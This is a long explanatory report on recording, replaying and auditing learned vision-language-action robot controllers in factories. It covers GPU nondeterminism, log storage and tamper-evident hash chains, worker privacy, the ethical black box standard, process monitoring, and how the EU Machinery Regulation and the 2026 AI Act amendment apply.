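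They also simulated what happens without such rules. A program computed the path of a bouncing ball while random delays sometimes made it read an old value. A hundred runs from the same start gave 100 different traces. With fixed timing rules, every run gave the same trace. The delays were artificial, so the experiment can't show how often this happens in a factory, but it shows that saving the seed is not enough to reconstruct a run.

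A seed reproduces the noise only if the replay uses the same random number generator and has drawn as many numbers before the decision as the original run did. Saving the 112 numbers themselves avoids this problem and takes 448 bytes.

Clock errors can reverse an audit's verdict. Suppose the scanner that detects people runs half a second ahead of the arm's clock. An operator walks in, and 0.2 seconds later the arm exceeds 250 mm/s, the limit when someone is present. The log shows the arm exceeding that speed 0.3 seconds before the operator arrives, so the limit appears not to have applied.

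For each intervention, the log should record both the command the filter received and the one it passed on. Interventions can also affect the replay, because some controllers build their starting noise from recently executed actions, so a filter's correction to one chunk changes the input for the next. Zhao and colleagues log human steering the same way, recording when the operator took over and which action they overrode.

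Researchers already keep records close to this list. *Labference* (2026), a benchmark for robots in laboratories, saves one file per run with the task and controller settings, hashes, all seeds and the intervention settings. Its event log records both the committed target and the measured one.

### Why another processor may give another action

Even if the log holds every item on the list, a replay may produce a different chunk. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result, as *Verde* (2025) explains. A machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gets 1,000, because rounding removes each 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,010. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums among many small units, and the split depends on the chip, the software library and how many requests the GPU handles together.

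In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested six text-to-image models. Four are diffusion models, which turn noise into pictures much as many VLAs turn noise into actions. When the researchers repeated a run with exactly the same set-up, they got a bit-for-bit identical image. When they kept the prompt and seed but generated the image in a batch with others, nearly every image changed. The size of the change varied widely. One diffusion model in 16-bit arithmetic stayed at 0.96 to 0.98 on a similarity scale where 1 is identical. Another fell to 0.68 in one 8-bit format but did not change at all in the two other formats tested.

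The new image was usually different but just as good. An investigator needs more than an equally good result, since a grip from the right may be as good as one from the left, but only one of them puts the arm near the operator's hand.

Controllers that predict actions as tokens are more exposed to this problem, because a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and every later token then depends on that choice. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) tested language models that always pick the most likely token on three types of GPU. In 16-bit arithmetic, a median of about 85% of problems gave different text on at least one pair of GPU types. 32-bit arithmetic reduced this to about 0.5% at worst but did not eliminate it. Action chunks are usually much shorter than worked answers, so a smaller share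 of them would probably change.

The practical remedy is to replay the run on the same type of processor, with the same libraries, and one request at a time if the cell runs that way. *EigenAI* (2026) concludes that repeatable results require a single GPU architecture, so a plant that replaces its computers would do well to keep an old one for replays. Even a comparison of trained models can depend on the device. *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) found that one of its measures differed by 2% to 4% between a CPU and a GPU, and its experiment records list the device next to the seed.

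The log should also hold the action chunk that the network originally produced. Investigators can then see what the VLA commanded without relying on a replay, and can check any replay against the original. If the two chunks agree to within a hundredth of a millimetre, the investigator can start changing inputs with some confidence. A difference of 80 mm means that the log is missing something or that the two processors produced different results from the same inputs. Such errors do not build up over a run, because each replayed decision starts from saved images rather than from the result of the previous replayed action.

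### Replaying the model does not replay the cell

Simulators can repeat a whole run. *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a set of simulated household tasks for humanoid robots, saves a snapshot when a demonstration begins and then every action. Twenty replays of one demonstration were identical at every step. The snapshot has to be detailed, so it includes positions and velocities, the internal state of the robot's controller, and the starting guess that the physics program uses to solve for contact forces. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a recorder that also has to save every change the benchmark's own code makes to the scene between steps.

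Nobody can save the complete state of a factory and restore it later. An investigator can send the saved commands to the real arm, and it will follow nearly the same path, but the bracket will sit a millimetre from its original position and the oil film will be thicker or thinner. If the blow happened because a bracket jammed and then sprang free, the arm may repeat its motion fifty times without another jam.

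Saved images are valid inputs to a replay only while the arm moves as it did in the original run. Suppose the arm originally went left, and a replay with different noise sends it right. The next saved image still shows the scene after the move left, so the investigator can trust only the first changed chunk. Continuing the replay beyond that chunk requires a simulator or the real cell, and produces a new run rather than a reconstruction of the old one.

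### What storage costs

The table starts with a seven-joint arm that records five signals per joint, each as a 4-byte number, 1,000 times a second. The last two rows are for the bracket cell, whose VLA makes 100,000 decisions in its working day.

| Recording | Calculation | Amount per day |
|---|---|---|
| Joint signals, round the clock | 7 × 5 × 4 bytes × 1,000 × 86,400 s | 12 GB |
| Uncompressed colour video, round the clock | 3 cameras × 640 × 480 × 3 bytes × 30 × 86,400 s | about 7 TB |
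| Only the images that the VLA used | 3 cameras × 640 × 480 × 3 bytes × 100,000 | 276 GB |
| Starting noise and action chunks | 2 × 112 × 4 bytes × 100,000 | 90 MB |

A year of joint signals takes 4.4 TB, which fits on one large disk, while a year of raw video takes about 2,600 TB, or about 600 times as much. Storage cost therefore doesn't justify leaving the motion, the noise or the chunks out of the log.

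Ordinary video compression makes the recording much smaller, but it alters the pixels, so the network receives slightly different images in a replay. A plant can keep compressed video for people to watch and save the network's input images without loss. If the network first shrinks each image to, say, 224 by 224 pixels, saving the shrunken copies takes only 45 GB a day.

### Recording only around events

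A method that needs less storage is to hold the latest 30 seconds of video in memory and save it only when an event such as a protective stop occurs. If the bracket cell saves the 30 seconds before each stop and the 10 seconds after it, and there are 50 stops a day, it saves 2,000 seconds of video a day. That takes 166 GB, compared with 3.3 TB for the whole working day.

The method loses any event that doesn't set off a trigger. If the robot fits a bracket upside down without resistance on Tuesday and a customer finds it on Thursday, the cell has already overwritten the video. The method also loses slow causes. If oil began to build up three hours before the blow, the saved half minute shows oily brackets but not when they first appeared. A trigger can also fail together with the part it monitors. If a dead force sensor lets the arm press too hard, it won't start a recording either.

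Losing the ordinary runs is a less obvious problem. An investigator who has only the 50 stops can't tell whether the arm always passes that close to the operator's side of the table or did so only on Tuesday. Engineers also need successful runs to set a monitor's alarm threshold.

A sensible compromise is to keep the small signals and chunks continuously, and to save full video around events and for a few cycles chosen at random. Twenty random cycles a day would add only 33 GB. The owner should compare any legally required retention period with how long faults in the product take to appear.

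### Showing that nobody has changed the log

After an injury, the company that holds the log may have reasons to alter it. A hash chain makes changes detectable. Each record receives a hash computed from its own contents and the previous hash:

hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If somebody lowers a speed from 320 to 240 mm/s in record 5,000, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it.

The person who changed the speed can still recompute all the later hashes and present a consistent new chain. *Traceable World State* (2026), which uses such a chain for robot records, acknowledges that this neither proves who wrote the log nor prevents someone from replacing all of it. An auditor therefore needs a trusted copy of the final hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) adds that if the operator runs an append-only log, outsiders must still trust the operator. The bracket cell could send its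 latest hash to an insurer or a timestamping service every hour. A hash takes 32 bytes and reveals nothing about the work.

Some researchers publish the hashes on a blockchain. *Hyperledger Fabric Blockchain and ROS 2 Integration for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2022) cites an early recorder of this kind for robots with limited computing power. One factory and its insurer probably don't need a blockchain.

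A chain cannot supply a record that was never added to it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), built for software agents, states that it does not try to guarantee completeness. If someone unplugs the force sensor before a risky trial, the chain will still be intact but will contain no force readings. Numbered records and a regular signal that the recorder is working would at least reveal the gap.

### Workers in the recording

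The cameras that provide the VLA with images of the fixture also film the operator's hands, and perhaps the operator's face. Protective stops show when someone walked up to the arm, and a 20-minute gap between stops shows when they stayed away. A manager could use the safety log to track each person's pace and breaks, and workers who expect that have a reason to cover a camera.

Blurring faces in the saved images protects people but makes the replay inaccurate, because the network received the unblurred originals. Cropping or masking the image before it reaches the network is better, because the log can then keep the exact input without the face. This won't work for a system that has to locate people.

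*Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of its records by default and can disclose them one event at a time. In the bracket cell, a safety representative could hold one of two keys, and the investigator would get only the minutes around 14:32. The chain should contain a hash of each video file, not the video itself. The owner can then delete old footage of workers, and an auditor can still check the remaining records.

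### The ethical black box

Winfield and Jirotka (2017) began the best-known attempt to standardise a robot's log when they proposed, in *The case for an ethical black box*, that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would store sensor readings and relevant internal states, which they argued investigators would need to discover how and why a robot caused an accident. They call the box "ethical" because they consider it irresponsible for an owner to deploy a robot among people without one.

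RoboTIPS, a British research project, then built trial versions. *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (Winfield, Robohub, 2021) describes one for the e-puck, a small wheeled robot. It logged two motors, eight infrared sensors, the battery level and a "decision code", with 1 for stop, 2 for turn left and so on. Data flowed only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder could not interfere with the robot. The team built another for the MIRO robot, according to *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Robohub, 2022).

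The draft itself is in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022), where "social" means designed to interact with people. It defines one record about the robot and the person responsible for it, one about the log, and a long series of operating records. When the memory is full, new operating records overwrite the oldest. Their fields include:

- the commanded and the actual value of each actuator
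- readings from touch, infrared, motion and temperature sensors
- microphone clips and camera stills
- text commands to the robot and its replies
- the robot's decision, as a code with an optional reason
- the robot's own clock time, in case it differs from the recorder's

Several of these fields suit the bracket cell. The commanded and actual values correspond to target and measured positions, and the text command could hold the VLA's instruction. But a maker would have to use the free fields for a model hash, a seed or a safety filter's correction, because none has its own field. The only required operating fields are the timestamps, the record length and the checksum, so a robot could comply while recording almost nothing about its behaviour.

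The draft's suggested timing is also far too slow for a factory, with motion records every 2 seconds and camera images every 10 seconds. In 2 seconds, the bracket VLA makes five decisions and the arm can travel half a metre.

The draft's checksum detects only accidental damage, because the specified function is not cryptographic and anyone who edits a record can compute a matching checksum. The draft also calls for a 64-bit checksum but allots it only eight hexadecimal characters, which hold 32 bits. In its sample log, a "Run" command has the same time as a "Halt" command eight records earlier, presumably because of a copying error. An investigator who found this in a real log would have trouble establishing the order of events. These faults are forgivable in a version 0.1 published for comment.

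### A mock accident investigation

The same project tested the recorder by staging accidents. Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020), in *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, planned one in which a neighbour finds an 85-year-old woman, played by an actor, collapsed at home beside her care robot. The neighbour and the paramedic would know that they were in a role play but not that there had been an accident. Investigators would then have one day to work out what had happened from the robot's log and written statements.

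*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a later accident, acted out in February 2024, involving a powered exoskeleton that helps the wearer lift boxes. The exoskeleton had a recorder that logged 12 values once a second: signals from muscle sensors on the upper arms, the decisions that activated the two elbow motors, and each elbow's position, torque and temperature.

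In the story, a worker named Paul argues with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul ignores advice to rest and keeps lifting alone. His exoskeleton then loses power and stiffens, so he can't raise his hands to protect himself when a box falls on his face. Two investigators who did not know the story inspected the scene, interviewed everyone and examined the log.

They never established whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no arm movement at the time, which suggested he had not. But a fault that day had lost all the muscle data, so they had little confidence in the answer. The readings were also a second apart, so the log could have missed a shove that began and ended between two of them.

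The investigators were much surer about the second accident, because every value in the log had dropped to zero when Paul fell. Winfield and colleagues call this unambiguous evidence of a power loss. Yet they also recommend adding a "heartbeat" record, which would show only that the robot is powered up and working, because a row of zeros could equally come from a fault in the recorder. The organisers had cut the power themselves, so the investigators were right, but they could not have been sure from the log alone.

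Much of the explanation came from people. No sensor recorded that a manager had told Paul to rest or that he had started without a supervisor. Afterwards, the investigators thought they should have read the log before the interviews to ask better questions. They also warned that a log can mislead because it is persuasive but incomplete. They struggled to interpret the data and wanted a tool that could plot trends and play the motion back.

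The exercise shows that investigators can answer a simple question with a simple log. It had no comparison group of investigators without a log, so it is hard to measure how much the log helped. It also did not test the harder problem in the bracket cell, where the network sends the arm to the wrong place while the power stays on and every sensor works.

### Does a network make decisions that a log can record?

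The decision field made sense for the robots its designers had in mind. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes a recorder for a robot with an explicit module for ethical reasoning. Storing that module's successive states would let an investigator "discover exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". The e-puck is simpler, but its program also selects "turn left" before the wheels move and could log "avoid obstacle right" as the reason.

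An end-to-end network such as the bracket VLA goes straight from images to actions, so it has no such step. The draft standard lets the maker decide what the codes mean, and the maker could write software that examines each chunk and logs "moving left", but that would only restate the motion in words. A useful test is to ask whether the robot would have acted differently if somebody had changed the recorded decision. The e-puck would have, at least if its program acts on the code, but changing the chunk's label would have had no effect because the software adds it after the network has finished.

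Many robots fall between these cases. In the system that Zhao and colleagues built to find spices in closed drawers, a large vision-language model makes a plan from named skills, such as opening a particular drawer. A monitor passes one skill at a time to π0.5, which produces the motion. The monitor chooses between branches of the plan by looking up a stored fact, such as whether the drawer contains the spice. The skill and the fact both pass the test, so the log should record both. The design also has a practical benefit, since the full system completed 73% of the spice task on average and π0.5 alone completed none of it.

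However, the researchers judged that most of the remaining problems were in π0.5's movements, not in the choice of skills. In those cases, the log would show which skill failed but not why the gripper missed the handle.

*Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026) writes the whole controller as a program of named actions and if-else choices. One version retried a movement at three heights but always held the tool at the same angle. Reading the log beside the code made it easy to see that the program had no option to change the angle. The approach avoids the problem of auditing an unreadable model rather than solving it, because this controller, unlike a VLA, can be read.

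For the bracket VLA, the most accurate entry under "decision" is the action chunk itself, with the reason left blank. A blank is more useful to investigators than a reason filled in by a language model, unless experiments show that changing the stated reason changes the action.

### Reviewing an incident from a distance

The person investigating a run is often not in the factory. A robot maker may support hundreds of cells from one office, and the three cameras at the bracket cell together record about 33 hours of video a day. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists what its engineers want for reviewing a run: a slider to move through time, a three-dimensional reconstruction of the robot and its surroundings, and plots of the controller's variables. They point out that supervising a live robot is stressful and takes all of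 a person's attention, which means that much of what happens becomes clear only later.

*Making Robot Behaviors Automatically Transparent* (Walker, 2025) describes software that reduces the amount of data a reviewer has to go through. For a mobile robot with an arm, the software picks out key events from several kinds of recording and turns them into a written narration. For an industrial picking cell, it highlights the data most likely to matter to a remote reviewer. In user studies, the summaries helped people find and diagnose failures. Both robots ran on state machines, programs that move between named stages such as "grasp" and "lift". The bracket VLA has no named stages, so a similar tool would have to select events from force peaks, gripper changes, stops and disagreements between chunks.

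Reviewers sometimes need to run tests on the robot as well as read its log. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022) describes a remote interface that lets a technician choose a period, plot the black box data and download it. Its developers found that less skilled technicians can find the plots hard to interpret, so they added remote experiments and tests of single components. In the bracket cell, a technician could order the gripper to close while empty and compare the motor current with Tuesday's. Someone on site would have to keep people away from the arm during the test, because the remote operator can't see the whole room.

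A summary also influences which parts of the record a reviewer reads. If the software highlights the force peak at 14:32, the reviewer may never look at 14:10, when a cleaner bumped the camera. The highlights should therefore link to the full record. A reviewer who finds a likely cause should also check whether the same thing happened on days when nobody was hurt.

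## What factories record and what machinery law requires

Factories were checking work by measuring it long before robots used learned controllers. When a worker tightens a screw with an electric screwdriver, the tool can record the torque and the angle of turn and reject a bad joint within a second. The factory can do this without knowing why the worker moved as they did.

### Judging a joint by its curve

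A screw turns easily until its head touches the part. The torque then climbs steeply as the screw stretches and clamps the parts together. A screwdriving station might accept a joint if the final torque is between 9 and 11 N·m and the screw has turned 40 to 70 degrees since its head touched the part. A cross-threaded screw reaches that torque too early, while a stripped one keeps turning without reaching it.

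The angle matters because torque is only an indirect measure of clamping force. Engineers usually estimate the force as

F = T / (K · d)

where T is the torque, d the screw's diameter and K a friction number. At 10 N·m, a dry 6 mm screw with a K of 0.20 clamps with about 8.3 kN. Oil on the thread may lower K to 0.15, which raises the force to 11.1 kN, a third more, although the torque reading is the same. The oily screw has stretched further and so has turned further, and the angle can reveal it.

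Presses that push bearings or pins into holes record force against depth in a similar way. The force should climb steadily as more of the part enters the hole, then jump when the part reaches the bottom. A low force throughout suggests a loose fit, and an early jump suggests the part has tilted or stuck. The bracket cell could use such a curve. If a seated bracket sits 20 mm deep and the force jumps at 17 mm, the bracket has probably jammed, even if the force peaked at 45 N and the run therefore passed the 60 N rule.

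In spot welding, the recorded current can look normal even when the joint is bad. Two electrodes squeeze metal sheets together and pass a large current through them to heat them. The heat equals the square of the current times the resistance times the duration, so 10,000 amperes through 100 millionths of an ohm for 0.2 seconds produces 2,000 joules. If a fifth of the current flows through a neighbouring weld instead, the joint gets only 64% of that heat, but a recorder on the power supply still shows 10,000 amperes. Manufacturers therefore also test samples of welds with ultrasound or by tearing them apart.

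None of these checks depends on what guides the tool, so the same window would separate good joints from bad ones if a VLA guided the screwdriver. Process curves can also catch some of the defects that speed and force limits miss, provided someone has established what a good curve looks like for that joint.

### Charts for drift and detectors for unusual runs

Each curve a factory records can be acceptable even as the curves gradually drift in the wrong direction. Factories have used statistical process control to detect such drift for about a century. An engineer measures a stable process, calculates its average and standard deviation, and investigates any later value more than three standard deviations from the average. If the values are normally distributed, a stable process produces a false alarm about once in 370 measurements.

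If the peak force in the bracket cell averages 40 N with a standard deviation of 3 N, the control limits are 31 and 49 N. An insertion at 52 N would meet the 60 N rule but still be worth investigating. At 2,000 cycles a day, these limits would also produce about five false alarms daily. Charting the average of each bin of 50 brackets instead narrows the limits to 38.7 and 41.3 N and reduces false alarms to about one every nine days. If a film of oil then shifted the average by 2 N, the chart would probably show it within a bin or two. These narrow limits are valid only if insertions from the same bin are independent, so a careful engineer would set them from the variation between bins.

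The chart is still useful for a learned controller, but it is more complicated to use. If grips from the left average 44 N and grips from the right 36 N, the overall average moves whenever the proportion of left grips changes, even if nothing is wrong. Charting left and right grips separately solves this. The engineer also has to start new charts after each model update, because the old averages describe the old controller.

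Anomaly detection extends the idea from one number to many signals at once. *The voraus-AD Dataset for Anomaly Detection in Robot Applications* (Brockmann, Rudolph and colleagues, 2023) presents machine data from a robot that picked up and placed objects, including runs with deliberately introduced faults. The paper's detector, trained only on normal runs, estimated how probable each new recording was under the normal pattern and flagged the improbable ones. Its ROC-AUC was 6.2 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods.

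Such a detector will probably do worse if applied unchanged to a VLA. A taught arm repeats nearly the same path, so a small rise in motor current stands out. The bracket arm may take a different path on every cycle, so the detector's normal range has to cover all of those paths. Engineers could calculate the current that the measured motion should have required and monitor only its difference from the measured current. That would distinguish a worn joint from an unusual reach, but the detector would no longer respond to a strange path that the arm followed accurately.

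### What companies disclose

Companies that run learned controllers mostly publish totals, which are hard to compare. Neuromeka's are among the most useful because they include the running time and the number of insertions and failures, so a reader can calculate an interval. Nomagic reports that its VLA roughly halved how often a robot got stuck and needed a person. That ratio could describe a fall from 20 calls for help per thousand picks to 10, or from 2 to 1.

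The humanoid-robot maker Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in over 1,250 hours at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Its performance measures included accuracy above 99% per shift and a target of zero human interventions per shift. At exactly 99%, about 900 of those parts would have been loaded incorrectly. The target is sensible, but an auditor would want the actual number of interventions.

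Remote help makes success rates harder to interpret. If the bracket arm got stuck 40 times a day and a remote operator rescued 38 of those cycles, the cell would finish 99.9% of its cycles, while the VLA alone would have finished 98%. The owner can use the first figure to predict how many brackets the cell will produce, but an auditor needs the second to judge how well the controller works.

The rate also determines the cost of supervision. A robot that makes 600 picks an hour and calls for help once every hundred picks needs a person six times an hour. If each call takes 30 seconds, the robot occupies 5% of that person's time, so one operator could support at most 20 robots, and fewer in practice because calls overlap. Companies have a commercial reason to count interventions carefully, and perhaps also to keep the count private. A buyer can ask for the count in the contract, broken down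 by cause and by whether a person on site or a remote operator took over.

### The Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will require some machines to keep records. It replaces a directive from 2006. A bracket cell that a maker lawfully put on the market in December 2026 may remain in use without meeting the new requirements. A factory that builds a cell for its own use counts as the manufacturer and has the same duties as a company that sells one.

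Most manufacturers assess their own machines. The regulation requires testing by an outside body only for certain categories, although the policy paper *Embodied AI* (2025) describes outside bodies as testing whether machines meet the requirements. Two of these categories cover safety components and built-in systems that have "self-evolving behaviour" and use machine learning to ensure a safety function. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", although several of its other duties also depend on the term.

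Annex III contains the technical requirements. The table lists those that matter most for an audit and applies them to a cell where a VLA moves the arm and a separate safety controller enforces the speed limit.

| Requirement | Machines or software covered | Effect on the bracket cell |
|---|---|---|
| Perform no action beyond the defined task and movement space | Control systems with self-evolving behaviour | Covers the VLA, if a network with fixed weights counts as self-evolving |
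| Keep a log of interventions and uploaded safety software for five years | All control systems | Covers versions of the safety controller, but the VLA only if it is safety software |
| Keep data on safety-related decisions for one year | Software that ensures a safety function, in machines with self-evolving behaviour | Covers the speed limiter's decisions, but probably not the VLA's |
| Collect evidence of changes to the installed software or its configuration | All machinery | Apparently covers a change of VLA |
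| Communicate planned actions to operators, where relevant | Machines with self-evolving behaviour | Same condition as the first row |

An auditor can easily check the limit on movement space. Conventional software can enforce it, and position readings show any breach. The limit on the task is harder to check, particularly for a robot that accepts written instructions. If an operator leaves a pen in the bin and the arm tries to insert it in the fixture, the arm has stayed inside its space at a permitted speed but has probably gone beyond its task. Detecting this requires a camera or a sensor that checks the part.

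The manufacturer defines the machine's limits and intended use in its risk assessment, and the wording it chooses affects how much an auditor can check. An auditor can check the robot's behaviour against "insert brackets of type A", but "handle parts as instructed" rules out very little.

### The five-year and one-year records

The five-year log would help an investigator establish which safety software was running on the day of an accident. But the five years run from the upload of the software, so it is unclear when they start for an intervention that involved no upload, such as a change to the assumed walking speed. A neighbouring section requires the machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to make that information easily accessible at all times. A manufacturer could reasonably list the safety controller and leave out the VLA.

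The one-year duty comes closer to requiring a record of the controller's behaviour, but it applies only to data on safety-related decisions by "software based safety systems ensuring safety function". The regulation uses "safety function" only for functions that serve a protective measure. Slowing the arm near an operator fits that definition, but putting a bracket in a fixture doesn't, even if a complex network controls the task.

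The full wording of the law ties the logging duty to the safety system, but short summaries can leave this out. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, states that makers of self-evolving machinery must ensure the logging of "safety-relevant decision-making processes". A factory owner might take that to include every choice a VLA makes near a person.

Because a separate safety layer protects people, the law probably doesn't require anyone to record the VLA's decisions. If the manufacturer relied on the VLA to avoid the operator, the VLA would be ensuring a safety function, and the one-year duty would cover its decisions, again assuming that it counts as self-evolving.

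The safety layer's own record should still show an authority how often the limiter slowed the arm. It will also show that the VLA commanded 400 mm/s only if the manufacturer regards the incoming command as part of the limiter's decision. The regulation specifies no fields, sampling rate or format.

Both records are required only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. This law gives injured operators, safety representatives and insurers no right to them. The word "exclusively" in the regulation most naturally limits the purpose of the duty to keep the records, and on that reading a company can still use its own logs to investigate an accident. But a company might cite the word when refusing a request from someone else.

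Data protection law also makes it uncertain how long companies may keep safety data. The legal scholar Mahler points out in *Navigating the Machinery Regulation* that if the data are personal, the General Data Protection Regulation allows companies to keep them only as long as the purpose requires. The Machinery Regulation sets a retention period of one year and does not address the conflict. A scanner that records only distances raises this problem less often than a camera that films the operator's face.

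Official guidance is further along for the five-year log than for the one-year record. CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a draft European standard, covers the five-year log and protection against corruption, but not the safety of control systems. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's expert group approved a chapter of the Commission's own guide on the log and protection against corruption on 5 November 2026, while the editors had not yet agreed on the chapter about AI safety functions. The Commission's guide will not be legally binding, but it would show manufacturers who must comply in January how officials read the regulation.

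### What it is going to do and why

The regulation also requires a manufacturer, where relevant, to adapt a self-evolving machine to communicate its planned actions to operators comprehensibly, "such as what it is going to do and why". Read alone, this might seem to require an explanation of the network's reasoning.

The context supports a milder reading. The requirement is one of the ergonomic principles, listed next to avoiding a work rate set by the machine, in a section that aims to reduce discomfort, fatigue and stress. "Why" appears in brackets as an example. Under the general principles of Annex III, if the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet, the manufacturer must come as close to it as it can.

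It is difficult to tell an operator even what the bracket VLA is about to do, because the arm's committed plan covers only 0.4 seconds and is over almost before the operator could read a message about it. The instructions the VLA receives from another program cover a longer period. A display could truthfully show "fetching the next bracket because the fixture is empty", since that program would not have sent the instruction if the fixture had been full.

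That message gives the reason for the task, which is probably what an operator needs to stand in the right place, but it doesn't give the reason the arm swung left. A reason written by a language model would be no more trustworthy on a display than in a log. A lamp that lights on the side the arm is about to enter would be a more limited aid, and easier to test.

### Does a network with fixed weights evolve?

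Most VLAs in factories learn during training and then run with fixed weights. Several of these duties apply to the cell only if such a network counts as "self-evolving".

A network that doesn't change while it works isn't self-evolving in ordinary English. The explanatory recitals at the start of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery*, as adopted in 2023, offer some support for this reading. Recital 12 describes machines that can learn to perform new actions, and recital 32 refers to an intended evolution of behaviour during a product's life. Recital 55 excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving" from compulsory outside assessment.

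Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, interprets the regulation's terms as referring to autonomy and self-learning, and gives a robot that improves its route with experience as an example of self-learning. The bracket VLA doesn't learn as it works, so on this reading it would fall outside the rules for self-evolving machines until someone let it train on the factory floor.

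Recital 54 supports the opposite reading. It says that systems with self-evolving behaviour need an outside assessment when they ensure safety functions, because their data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity make them risky. A network with fixed weights also depends on its training data and is opaque, even if it no longer learns. Recital 55 describes the excluded software as "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", which does not fit a network well, because a network is trained rather than programmed in the usual sense.

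The Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* adopts this wider reading. Its working definition covers any machine-learning software that operates on generalisations from data, including software that finished training before use. Intertek (2025), a commercial testing company, also argues that the term covers frozen neural networks, because the risk comes from learned behaviour regardless of when the learning took place.

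Both organisations sell assessments, so the wider reading brings them work. The Danish institute's view still matters because its certification arm is a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to examine machines. A manufacturer that goes there for a certificate will be assessed under that definition.

The wider reading fits the law's purpose better, but the narrower one fits its wording better, so a court could go either way. For a person-detecting camera with a frozen network, a cautious manufacturer will probably pay for an outside examination rather than risk learning after an accident that the law required one. The stakes are lower for the bracket VLA, because it ensures no safety function and needs no outside examination under either reading. The choice of reading still affects the limit on its task, the communication of its plans and the one-year record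 of the safety controller beside it.

A frozen network that receives updates does not clearly count as self-evolving. If the supplier retrains the VLA every month, its behaviour evolves, but people at the supplier make the changes. The recitals require the manufacturer's risk assessment to cover software updates that the manufacturer already foresees. An unforeseen change can count as a "substantial modification", and whoever makes it must then assess the machine again.

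The threshold for that is high. The change must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk, and it must also require new guards, protective devices or measures for stability or strength. An update that altered how the VLA approaches every bracket, but left the existing safeguards adequate, would not meet it. The machine's legal assessment would remain valid even though the statistical evidence about the old version would no longer apply to the new one.

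### The 2026 change to the AI Act

Until July 2026, the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, was due to fill some of these gaps. It sets detailed duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including risk management, control of training data, automatic logs and reports of serious incidents. For AI in products, the Act divides existing product laws into two lists, Section A and Section B. The duties apply directly to products under Section A, but nearly all of them apply to products under Section B only through the product's own legislation.

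The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The European Commission must now add the relevant AI Act requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules the Commission makes under powers in an existing law. The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028. According to a summary by Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026), they must reflect requirements including data governance, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

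Manufacturers had argued that two overlapping laws would make them do the same work twice. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the aim is to spare a company from assessing its AI safety component under one law and then the complete machine, including that component, under another. The manufacturers' argument is strongest for small firms, and the recitals to the Machinery Regulation class about 98% of companies in the sector as small or medium-sized.

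The amendment arrived at short notice and long remained contentious, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German body that deals with safety standards. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) sets out the European Trade Union Confederation's objection that lawmakers removed protection unnecessarily, because the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication. The Omnibus itself gives this objection some support, because one of its recitals lists three provisions that let companies combine the two sets of procedures.

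Their claim that the Machinery Regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific duties goes somewhat too far. Its limits on task and movement space, one-year record and outside assessment of learned safety systems are all aimed at machines of this kind. But the regulation does not yet match the AI Act's rules on training data or quality management, which would help an auditor find out that no demonstration included an oily bracket.

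They also describe a two-year gap in protection, but the AI Act's duties for machinery had not yet begun to apply. Those duties were due in August 2027, and the Omnibus postponed them to August 2028 for products that remain in Section A. Machinery will get its new rules at the same time if the Commission meets its deadline. Workers therefore wait an extra year, and they risk the Commission being late or carrying over weaker rules. In the meantime, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show conformity, but as Ståhl and Romani observe, a standard can't create a protection that the law lacks.

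Their main example is a forklift truck that uses AI to brake before a collision. The truck fails to recognise a colleague, and the driver and safety representative have no record from which to find out why. From January 2027, a new truck of this kind should keep such a record, at least on the wider reading of "self-evolving", because emergency braking is plainly a safety function. The driver and the representative still could not demand to see it, and in this case that may matter more than the lack of a record.

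The Omnibus also revised the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. A recital adds that systems meant solely for automation, user assistance or optimisation do not fulfil a safety function. Ståhl and Romani worry that any further narrowing could push AI-supported braking out of the high-risk class.

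That seems unlikely under the present text, since a brake that fails to engage endangers people whatever the manufacturer calls it. But the label still matters. DGUV Forum, a magazine of Germany's statutory accident insurers, notes that assistance systems currently offer a way to use AI for workplace safety without a rigorous safety proof. This can be useful when the system only adds to existing protection, but it becomes dangerous when people start to rely on the system.

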